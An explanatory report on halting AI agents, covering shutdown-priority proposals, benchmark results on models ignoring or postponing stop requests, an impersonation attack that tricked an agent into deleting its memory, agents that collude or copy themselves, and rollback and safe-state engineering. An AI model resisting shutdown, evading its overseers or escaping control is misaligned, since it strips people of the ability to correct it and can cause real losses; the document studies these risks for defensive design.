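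Another approach is to make obeying a stop command outrank everything else. A finite penalty for disobedience cannot guarantee this. If ignoring a stop command loses an agent 1,000 points, an agent that expects 1,500 points from finishing its task will ignore the command, and the same can happen with any finite penalty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an ordinary scale of points cannot express the rule that disobeying a stop is never acceptable. The stop needs lexical priority, meaning that the agent would compare two actions on task performance only if both obeyed the stop, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters are the same. Perez notes that this works only if the surrounding systems can bring an agent that stops at once into a safe state.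 It also assumes that developers can give a model such a strict ordering, which training with examples and rewards does not guarantee.

Conitzer's proposal makes shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The AI runs inside two nested enclosures, with an off switch in the space between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities can break out and reach the switch. For example, the developer could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then shut itself down immediately. A weaker AI can't reach the switch, so it pursues its second goal and does useful work.

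Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous AI, but it depends on four assumptions. Any AI with dangerous abilities must have more than enough ability to escape the inner enclosure. Developers must test an AI of intermediate ability before they build a dangerous one. That AI must press the switch before doing anything else. Once it does, the developers must stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last looks particularly doubtful given how quickly OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026.

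### What tests of real models have found

According to Perez, experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models often resisted shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow themselves to be shut down. By contrast, when Chen Chen and colleagues put models in realistic and entirely benign scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was 15.8%. This was among the lowest rates for the misaligned behaviours they measured, compared with 26.0% for minimising effort.

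Schlatter's team wanted to find out whether resistance could occur at all, so they put finishing a task in direct conflict with allowing a shutdown. The other study's scenarios put no such pressure on the model, so they are closer to ordinary work. Unclear instructions probably also raised the rates in the high-pressure tests. Thorstad cites work by DeepMind researchers in which resistance in three leading models disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. Nobody has measured how often agents resist in real use, and neither study's figure is an estimate of it. Even the lower figure, about one in six, would be far too high for an agent that can move money.

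Results for models from 2026 are mostly better. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the test program to check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. The study ran 63,000 trials with seven models and six versions of the request, on two sets of benchmark tasks and on recordings of real developers' sessions. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the software-repair benchmark, 3.6% on the command-line benchmark and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

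The averages hide large differences between models. In some earlier runs, the models had no way to check who sent the request, and most were much less compliant. The table, from Biyani and colleagues, gives the share of trials in which each model did not stop.

| Model | Command-line tasks, request can be checked | Command-line tasks, request cannot be checked | Developers' sessions, request can be checked |
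|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of the requests to ignoring none. Some reluctance to obey an unverified message is sensible, since an agent that stops for anyone will also stop for an impostor. But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, because 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the test program had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, a Chinese model, once checked a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Another time, Kimi received a request to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and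 took this as a reason to hurry.

On the two benchmarks, models that failed to comply usually just issued the next command, without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss most of the failures. Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. In the developers' sessions, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average rate there.

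The tests leave out some of the most worrying possibilities. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent which manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would get a perfect score. They also tested only whether models would resist being stopped for the sake of an assigned task, so the results are little evidence of how a model that had picked up harmful goals in training would behave. All the tasks involved software, and newer models have since come out. The models may also have realised that they were being tested. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark transcripts as very probably tests, but rated the developers' sessions about as test-like as transcripts of real use.

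### Designing for an agent that may refuse

These results suggest some improvements that take little work. A firm can sign its stop requests and let the agent check the signature. It can tell the agent in advance how to stop and what to do with unfinished work. The developer can include stop requests in training, and should not score an interrupted task as a failure, which would repeat the mistake with the warehouse robot. The off-switch game also gives a reason to put someone competent in charge of stops, since the agent in it has less incentive to defer to a person who makes more mistakes.

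None of this guarantees that an agent will stop. Perez argues that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one of the factors that affect what the model does. Training can change how much influence the instruction has, but nobody can yet prove that it will do so in every situation. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, agents would ignore three orders in every thousand. These failures probably won't be independent, because copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

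So a stop should not depend on the agent's consent. A model's output has no effect until other software acts on it. The building firm can ask its agent to stop and have the bank cancel the agent's token at the same time. The bank will then reject the agent's next payment order even if the agent ignores the request. If the agent complies, it can also list the invoices it left half-processed.

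## Where a running agent can be stopped from outside

When the bank cancels the agent's token, the payments stop but the agent keeps running. It can still read the mailbox, write to the timber merchant and promise that the money is on its way. To halt the whole agent, people have to act in several places, which usually belong to different firms.

### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt a running agent. A halt at any one of them is only partial.

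| Site | What a halt achieves | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued | Model developer |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | This copy of the program ends | A copy that someone starts elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
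| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its tool calls under way | Model developer |
| The processors | No access to computing power | Chips that buyers already have | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

If the developer halts the model just after the agent has issued a payment order for €4,000, the order can still reach the bank, because the agent's program already has it and can send it without the model. The same can happen if the developer shuts down the model's servers, which also cuts off every other customer. Blocking only the building firm's account avoids cutting off the others, provided the developer can tell which requests come from the firm. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't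 sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Neither measure works against a firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, because the developer has no connection to cut. A program that can use several models may also switch to another if it loses access to one.

Cutting off a tool is more selective, but the agent may have another way to get the same result. An agent that loses its payment tool can still log in to the bank's website if it has a browser and the firm's banking password. Blocking the agent at the bank is therefore safer than removing one tool, because all these routes end at the bank. Shutting down the agent's server closes all the routes that start there, but cloud systems often restart a program automatically after it crashes, so the operator also has to turn that feature off.

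Controls on processors are mostly ideas so far. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several that a data centre could adopt, including kill switches on chips, limits on the connections between them, and outside measurements that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, call cutting the power a weak backstop at best. Officials would first have to find where the agent is running. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them going in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If the power does fail, investigators may lose logs they need, and cutting it won't recall emails the agent has already sent.

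In the July 2026 intrusion, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart communicated through a shared store of software components, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perez notes that this channel was another possible place to intervene. Blocking it would have left every agent running but stopped them from using it to pass stolen credentials to one another.

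### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, takes the perspective of an official who has to order a stop. It sorts interventions by level, owner and action. The levels run from hardware up to the software and networks through which an agent acts. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out an order, which may not be the firm that built the system. The actions at each level range from narrow to broad. For example, a network's owner could block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre's owner could disconnect a single chip or the entire site.

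Perez's list is more useful for working out what will survive a halt, and the CSET scheme for working out how much else the halt will shut down. Unlike Perez's list, the scheme also treats the network as a separate level. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, then establish who owns that measure, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require a combination of broader measures, and more coordination between firms.

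This advice depends on knowing where the incident comes from, which Hugging Face didn't know during the July intrusion.

### Doing less than shutting down

If a firm can only leave an agent running or kill it, the firm will be tempted to wait until it is certain that something is wrong. Milder measures let it act on a suspicion.

An operator can throttle a running agent, for instance to one payment a minute, while someone investigates a problem. The operator can also pause the agent, keeping its memory and unfinished work so that it can resume later. Redirecting the agent, for example by telling it to skip one supplier's invoices and finish the rest, works only if it follows the new instruction. Isolating the agent cuts it off from other systems but leaves it running, so investigators can see what it does next. Revoking its credentials removes its authority at services such as a bank or mail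 provider, whatever it then tries to do. Terminating the agent ends its program and may lose any unsaved data.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges such measures as a ladder, from rate limits on tool calls to a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. The order shouldn't be rigid. If the bookkeeper suspects that someone has stolen the bank token, revoking it should come first, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

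These controls should also be outside the agent. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a separate control plane, software that manages the agent but takes no part in the model's reasoning, so the agent can't ignore or disable it. Shapira and colleagues tested an agent called Ash that had no such control plane. Under pressure from a researcher who accused it of violating their privacy, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It then answered the next person who wrote to it, because it had no way to block incoming messages or halt its own processing.

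The developer has to build these controls and give them system privileges that the agent lacks. Huawei, for example, forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the back key or the function that ends a process. The developer also has to supply the intermediate settings, since a deployer can't easily add a pause to a product that only has an off switch. The deployer has to decide when to use each setting, because the developer can't know who is using the agent, and twenty payments in an hour may be routine for a builder but alarming for a village choir. Reversing the agent's actions is the responsibility of whoever controls the environment it ran in, which may be the deployer, the cloud operator or both.

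### Why sub-agents keep going

Many agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them part of a task. At the end of the month, the building firm's agent might divide 200 invoices among four sub-agents. Its program opens a new session for each one, with its own instructions, 50 invoices and a token for the bank. The parent agent then waits for the results.

If the bookkeeper terminates only the parent's session, the parent stops waiting, but the sub-agents keep working unless the program ties their sessions to the parent's. Each already has everything it needs to continue through its fiftieth invoice. They will then report to a session that no longer exists, so the bookkeeper also loses the easiest way to follow them. Scheduled tasks can also outlast a session. OpenClaw's scheduler can run a task separately from the agent's main session, so ending the conversation in which the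 agent set up the task doesn't necessarily cancel it.

To stop all of a parent agent's sub-agents, the program that runs them has to record which agent started which and end every session that descends from the parent. It helps if the service that issues access tokens links each sub-agent's token to the parent's, because cancelling the parent's token then cancels the rest. If the tokens are independent, whoever is stopping the agents has to find and cancel each one.

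A firm can also restrict how many sub-agents an agent may start and whether those sub-agents may start their own. If each agent can start four others, one parent can have 84 descendants (4 + 16 + 64) when delegation can go three levels deep, but only four when it is limited to one level. Anthropic's service for running agents limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents active at once.

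### Checking who sent the order

An agent that obeys every order to stop gives strangers a way to disable it, and possibly to take it over. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash refused requests from a researcher who had no authority over it. The researcher then changed their display name on the chat service Discord to Chris, the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

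The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusals and relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the messages. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email or text message may have no equivalent ID to check there. A digital signature works however the order is sent. The bookkeeper's software holds a secret key, and the control program holds a matching public key. To pause the agent, the software computes a signature from the secret key and the exact text of the order, such as "pause agent 3, 12:04, order 118". The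 control program uses the public key to verify that the signature matches the text. If anyone changes a character, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The time and order number let the control program reject a genuine order that an eavesdropper has copied and sent again later.

A valid signature shows whose key signed the order but not whether that person is allowed to give it, so the control program also needs a list of who may stop what. Perez argues that both checks, and the means of carrying out the stop, should work independently of the agent. The ShutdownMod tests, by contrast, left compliance up to the model.

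Strict checks can also prevent a stop that everyone would want. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account. Perez would require agent-controlled equipment to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use.

For an agent that handles only money and records, a firm could verify orders more strictly the more damage a false one would do. Any employee might be able to pause payments, while resuming them, deleting files or changing the owner would require a signature. Under that rule, the false Chris could at worst have stopped Ash temporarily, and Ash would have kept its memory and its owner.

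### What a delay costs

An agent keeps working while people notice a fault, decide what to do and wait for the stop to take effect. The amount at risk in the meantime is roughly

exposure = rate × size × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

where propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every system that has to act on it.

Imagine that the building firm's agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 20 payments a minute of €500 each. The bookkeeper receives an alert after 6 minutes and spends 30 minutes ruling out a false alarm, which is as long as OpenAI's new rule allows its staff. The bank then takes one minute to cancel the token. The exposure is

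20 × €500 × (6 + 30 + 1) = €370,000

If the bank had been enforcing a limit of one payment a minute, the same delays would have put €18,500 at risk. Without the limit, the firm would have to detect the fault, decide and stop the agent within 111 seconds to keep the exposure that low. Instant detection alone would still leave €310,000 at risk. An automatic pause that removed the 30 minutes of deliberation would leave €70,000 at risk, nearly four times the exposure under the limit. Limits that a firm sets beforehand can therefore reduce exposure more than a faster switch.

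The comparison slightly overstates the limit's benefit, because a slower fault may also take longer to notice. At the original rate, 120 payments go out in six minutes. If the alert goes off only after 120 suspicious payments, then at one a minute it will take two hours, and the exposure rises to €75,500, about a fifth of the original figure rather than a twentieth. A €20,000 cap on the daily total avoids this problem because it holds however late anyone notices the fault.

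Rate limits slow an agent down even when nothing goes wrong. At one payment a minute, the 200 invoices take three hours and 20 minutes instead of ten minutes. A builder can probably accept that delay, but a firm whose agent trades shares could not. The limit also has to apply to the bank account rather than to each agent, or the parent and its four sub-agents could together make five payments a minute.

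The formula treats every payment as a loss, although some may be legitimate and the bank may recover others. It is also of little use for harm that happens all at once. If an agent emails the entire customer database to a stranger, the first message does the damage, and only a restriction already in place could have prevented it.

### Permission that runs out

The stops described so far need a person or a monitor to order them. A firm can instead give an agent permission that expires unless it is renewed. The bank token might last ten minutes, after which the agent's program has to get a new one from a separate service. If the service refuses or loses contact with the program, the agent's authority ends when the token expires, and no one has to find the agent.

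How much this helps depends on how the renewal works. If the service renews every token until a person objects, the firm still has to detect the fault and decide to act. The short token may even delay the stop, because some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. In the example, propagation could then take ten minutes instead of one, raising the exposure to €460,000. If the service instead compares recent payments with the list of open invoices before each renewal, it would refuse to renew the token of an agent that was paying the same invoices repeatedly. The loss would then be at most ten minutes' worth, or €100,000, even if everyone was asleep. Perez likewise argues that the value of lapsing authorisation depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence. A breakdown of the renewal service would also halt every agent that relies on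 it, which can itself cause harm.

The same idea could apply to processors. As Perez recounts, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" for chips in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Each chip would contain a security module that lets it work only with a licence key, which would need periodic renewal. Withholding renewal could stop a data centre whose owner ignored every order, but a chip without a valid licence would presumably stop working for everyone using it. The scheme would also not affect chips already sold without the module.

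The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objects that building controls into chips would raise American chipmakers' costs and make their products less competitive. It also warns that users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computers, and adds that American policymakers would be outraged if another country did this to them. The concern about foreign users seems more serious, because licensing works only if the people who might misuse the chips buy the licensed ones.

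Licensed chips are still only a proposal. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that, as of October 2026, none in force covered the processors. Export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips, but not what buyers do with them.

### An agent with no single off switch

A capable agent might copy itself to many machines in several countries. No single switch would then stop it, and an order to one company would remove only some of the copies. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

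Even so, each copy needs a model to produce its next step, so it needs either access to someone's servers or enough computing power to run a model itself. To affect anything beyond its own machines, it also needs network connections and usually accounts and credentials. Companies can cut these off one by one, and the agent's targets can defend themselves without knowing where it is, as Hugging Face did. These measures may not destroy the agent, but they can greatly limit what it does.

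The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008, had no central off switch either. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and domain name registries worked together to contain it. The effort was voluntary, and Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Conficker's creators had to write each new version, whereas a capable agent might change its own methods as quickly as defenders blocked them.

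Finding every copy would be hard even with full cooperation. In July 2026 OpenAI at first overlooked a version running on its own computers, and an agent on strangers' machines would be much harder to trace. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power to a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they can identify. That excludes an agent that has already spread across unknown machines.

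The objection therefore holds for agents that have already escaped and spread, but most agents haven't. The building firm's agent runs on a known server, calls a known model and pays through one bank account. While that remains true, the firm can limit the agent's payments, block it from unfamiliar networks and prevent it from starting copies of itself. Once an agent has spread, the firm that deployed it can do little more than ask other companies to act.

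## Halting in a safe state and undoing what was done

A stop can work as intended and still do harm. If the bank cancels the building firm's token halfway through a batch of invoices, the payments stop, but only some suppliers have been paid, and the ledger may not show which. A system is in a safe state when neither it nor the work it left unfinished causes further harm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define the term.

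### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers of factory machines have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest under control, then cuts power. A category 2 stop also brings the arm to rest under control but leaves the power on.

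The robot arm makes a category 0 stop when it exceeds a safety limit or its safety controls develop a fault. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. This deviation is reasonable to accept when the controls may be faulty, because a gentler stop would depend on them.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives a cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension, as an example of a category 1 stop. Cutting the power at once would leave the sheet under tension and it might snap, so the mill lowers the tension gradually before the power goes off. A category 2 stop suits a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating while the machine is stopped. Category 2 doesn't count as an emergency stop, presumably because a machine that still has power can move again.

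A machine may be unsafe even with its power off. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, call disconnecting the motor the simplest way to prevent movement, but warn that their example circuits all assume the machine is safe without power. A hoist doesn't meet that assumption, because if its motor loses power while holding up a load, the load will fall unless a brake engages.

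Revoking all of an agent's credentials is like cutting the power to a machine, which is a category 0 stop. Letting the agent finish the current invoice before revoking its credentials is a category 1 stop. Pausing it with its credentials intact is a category 2 stop, and the agent could still use them if the pause failed. If a thief is directing the agent, the bookkeeper should cut its access immediately and sort out the half-finished work later. If the agent is only filing receipts under the wrong heading, it can safely finish what it is doing.

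### From the escalator to the railway

Perez compares an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway to show how stopping gets harder as systems get more complex. One button stops an escalator, but even then how it stops matters. In an ordinary stop, some escalators slow down over about a metre and a half so that riders keep their balance. An emergency stop is immediate and can throw people down the steps.

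Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak that operators were trying to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Operators therefore have to shut the plant down in a set order. Sensors, control logic and valves can do this automatically when a reading crosses a threshold, and plants commonly arrange the equipment so that a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards its safe state. Designers have to work out the shutdown order and define the safe state before anything goes wrong.

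A train that halts on open track also endangers the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

A modern passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm, but nobody told them that it had registered. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. People who order a stop need to know that someone has received the order, or they may try something more dangerous.

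A halted system also has to stay halted. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few handbrakes to hold it without the air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. The building firm could make a similar mistake on a small scale if its agent has to renew a block on a disputed direct debit every night, because switching the agent off would let the payment go out.

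### What a purchase leaves behind

Rollback and compensation are the two ways to deal with what an agent did before it halted. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A database can do this with an unfinished change because it keeps the old values until the change is complete. Compensation is a later action that offsets an effect nobody can delete, such as a refund after a payment. An action is irreversible if neither method can restore what was lost, as when an agent emails a trade secret to a competitor.

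Suppose the building firm's purchasing agent buys 40 roof beams from the timber merchant for €2,400. The agent reserves the beams on the merchant's website, places the order, pays, emails the merchant the delivery address and date, and records the purchase in the firm's ledger. The table shows what happens if someone stops the agent after each of these steps.

| Stopped after | What is left undone or wrong | What the firm can reverse |
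|---|---|---|
| Reserving the stock | The merchant is holding beams that nobody has ordered | The reservation, by releasing it or letting it expire |
| Placing the order | The firm owes €2,400 and nobody is about to pay it | The order, if the merchant accepts a cancellation, perhaps for a fee |
| Paying | The merchant has the money but no delivery address, and the ledger shows no payment | The payment, through a refund |
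| Emailing the merchant | A lorry may set out for a delivery that the ledger doesn't show | The delivery, if a second message arrives in time |
| Updating the ledger | Nothing, if the firm wanted the beams | The ledger entry, through a correction; the rest only as above |

Only the reservation can be almost fully rolled back. Undoing any later step depends on the merchant's cooperation, and some effects remain whatever the merchant does. Another customer may have gone elsewhere for beams while these were on hold, and nobody can take back an email the merchant has already read.

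The worst moment to stop is just after the payment. The ledger has no record of the purchase yet, so the bookkeeper, or the agent after a restart, may pay again. If the firm wants the beams, the quickest way to reach a safe state is to finish the purchase by sending the address and updating the ledger. If the agent has only made the reservation, cancelling it is easier. If the agent is suspect, a person or an ordinary program should finish the purchase instead.

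A stop can also interrupt a step. If the agent's program is stopped after sending a payment order but before receiving the bank's confirmation, its records don't show whether the money has gone. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference number and have the bank ignore any second order with the same number. The program can then resend the order without risk of paying twice.

Changing the order of the steps also helps. If the agent writes "about to pay €2,400 for 40 beams" in the ledger before it pays, whoever finds the interrupted purchase knows what to check. If the merchant allows the agent to pay last, a stop is more likely to come while the firm can still cancel cheaply. But the firm doesn't have to undo a completed purchase in reverse order. If the lorry leaves at seven, the bookkeeper should phone the merchant first and correct the ledger afterwards.

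Perez suggests that the law should require a delay before some actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a deleted file could stay recoverable, and an email could wait in an outbox. If the bank held the €2,400 for an hour, the firm could cancel the transfer in that time instead of asking for a refund. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. An agent that sells shares in a falling market can't wait an hour, and unwinding a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete.

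Perez also notes that many agents already in use have no rollback. Microsoft's internal AI standard at least requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every copy of the system.

### A stopped car in the road

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue a trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It may pull over or stop in its lane. A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it may block an ambulance.

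On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked and the resulting backlog added to congestion in some cases.

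City officials described a more serious failure. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of a March 2026 hearing, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

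The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest between four and five successful crossings for every stall. That rate might be tolerable if the stalls were scattered over a year, but not if they all happen during one emergency. Waymo also told Fortune (2025) that most active trips finished before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots, which could be true even if many of the cars stood in traffic for a long time before finishing their trips. At the hearing, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

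That ratio matters most when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose ten operators each take one minute to answer a request. They can handle 1,000 requests spread over a day, but if 1,000 cars ask at the same time, the last one waits 100 minutes for an answer. Stopping to ask for help is safe for one uncertain car but becomes dangerous when every car is uncertain for the same reason. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mexico Business News in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

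Later that day Waymo suspended its service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Like the chemical plant's shutdown, this stop had a defined end state and a sequence of steps for reaching it, whereas the earlier stalls had left each car wherever it stopped.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it shifts more decisions from people to the car. It also doesn't solve the problem of lost contact. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Koopman told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis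 can handle an earthquake.

Traffic problems continued in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked California for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. In November the cars caused backups during flooding. The following week Waymo stopped its whole San Francisco service before the next storms arrived, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). Stopping early is much the safest way to halt, because a car already in its depot can't block a fire engine, but operators can't do this for emergencies that come without a forecast, such as earthquakes and substation fires.

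### When an organisation can't afford to stop

An organisation that can't work without its agent will hesitate to stop it even when something looks wrong. San Francisco is in a stronger position with robotaxis, because it can manage without them during a storm.

Suppose the bookkeeper suspects that the agent is paying forged invoices, which would cost the firm €20,000 by the end of the day. If someone can make the urgent payments by hand, stopping the agent for a day costs €500, so a stop is worthwhile when the chance that the suspicion is right exceeds 500/20,000, or 2.5%. If nobody can, and work on the building sites stops for lack of materials, the stop costs €8,000 and the threshold rises to 40%, sixteen times as high, even though the agent is no safer.

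Firms may also lose an agent without choosing to. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 and took 19 days to restore it to everyone. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need to plan for one.

The building firm's plan could be as simple as giving the bookkeeper a separate bank login, a current list of approved suppliers and unpaid invoices stored outside the agent's memory, and enough practice to use them. For hospitals, banks and utilities, Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. A minimum is more realistic than normal service, and it would differ by sector. Some damage continues after an agent is halted, however. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity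 from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants take days to recover after the agent is stopped.

An untested plan may not work, so the firm could stop its agent without notice one quiet morning each quarter, at a different point in a purchase each time. It would then measure how long the agent kept acting, whether anyone could list the unfinished work, and how soon someone paid a supplier by hand. A little evidence suggests that preparation helps. After the death on the Massachusetts escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. This is only one case, and wide reporting of the earlier death may also have contributed to the faster response.

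### Records and restarting

Whoever stops an agent should preserve the evidence before ending the program. The firm can revoke the agent's credentials first, then copy its memory, task list and logs, and end the program last. Ending the program first might destroy the only list of the agent's tasks in progress. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where an agent can't alter them, and test that they can restore the records from those copies.

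The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how to decide when a halted system may run again. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, it let those already in the air continue to their next planned landing and set no date for a return to service. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying new pilot training and the corrections, including new software, that each aircraft needed before flying again. Fable 5 returned in a similar way. Anthropic trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that the government had objected to, and access returned in stages.

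Before restarting the agent, the building firm should at least find the cause of the failure, test the repair on the case that failed, and compare the ledger with the bank statement. A hasty fix can make matters worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Without the comparison, the agent will resume from inaccurate records and pay for the beams twice. The firm can then issue new credentials with a low payment limit and raise the limit as the agent proves reliable.

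### Whether this erases the savings

The building firm can keep people ready to do the agent's work and still keep most of the time the agent saves. Suppose the agent saves 20 hours a week, or 1,000 hours over a 50-week year. Each week, staff would spend an hour making payments manually to stay in practice and half an hour checking records. With four two-hour rehearsals a year, this would take 83 hours, about 8% of the saving.

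The objection is stronger for an insurer that has replaced fifty claims handlers, since keeping all fifty on standby would eliminate the saving. The insurer could keep five to handle urgent claims and still save money, though other customers would have to wait. Some systems do work that people could never do by hand, such as trading in thousandths of a second, so the only fallback is to do less of it or none.

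Some agents aren't worth having once the firm pays for a safe way to stop them. Their apparent savings came partly from leaving other people to deal with the failures. When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, the city's emergency crews had to move at least two of them. City officials told Waymo that this was not the crews' job, and the company's representatives acknowledged the point.

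## Governability: who may order a stop and on what evidence

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo itself decided when to take its robotaxis off the road. Whether a system is governable depends on who may make that decision, what they need to know first and whom they answer to afterwards.

The US Defense Department made "governable" one of the five ethical principles for AI that it adopted in February 2020, and repeated the principle in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The principle commits the department to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they behave in unintended ways. This is mostly an engineering requirement, close to interruptibility, and does not specify who may deactivate a system or on what evidence. A military can leave those questions open because it already has a chain of command, but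 there is no such chain for an agent whose parts belong to several firms.

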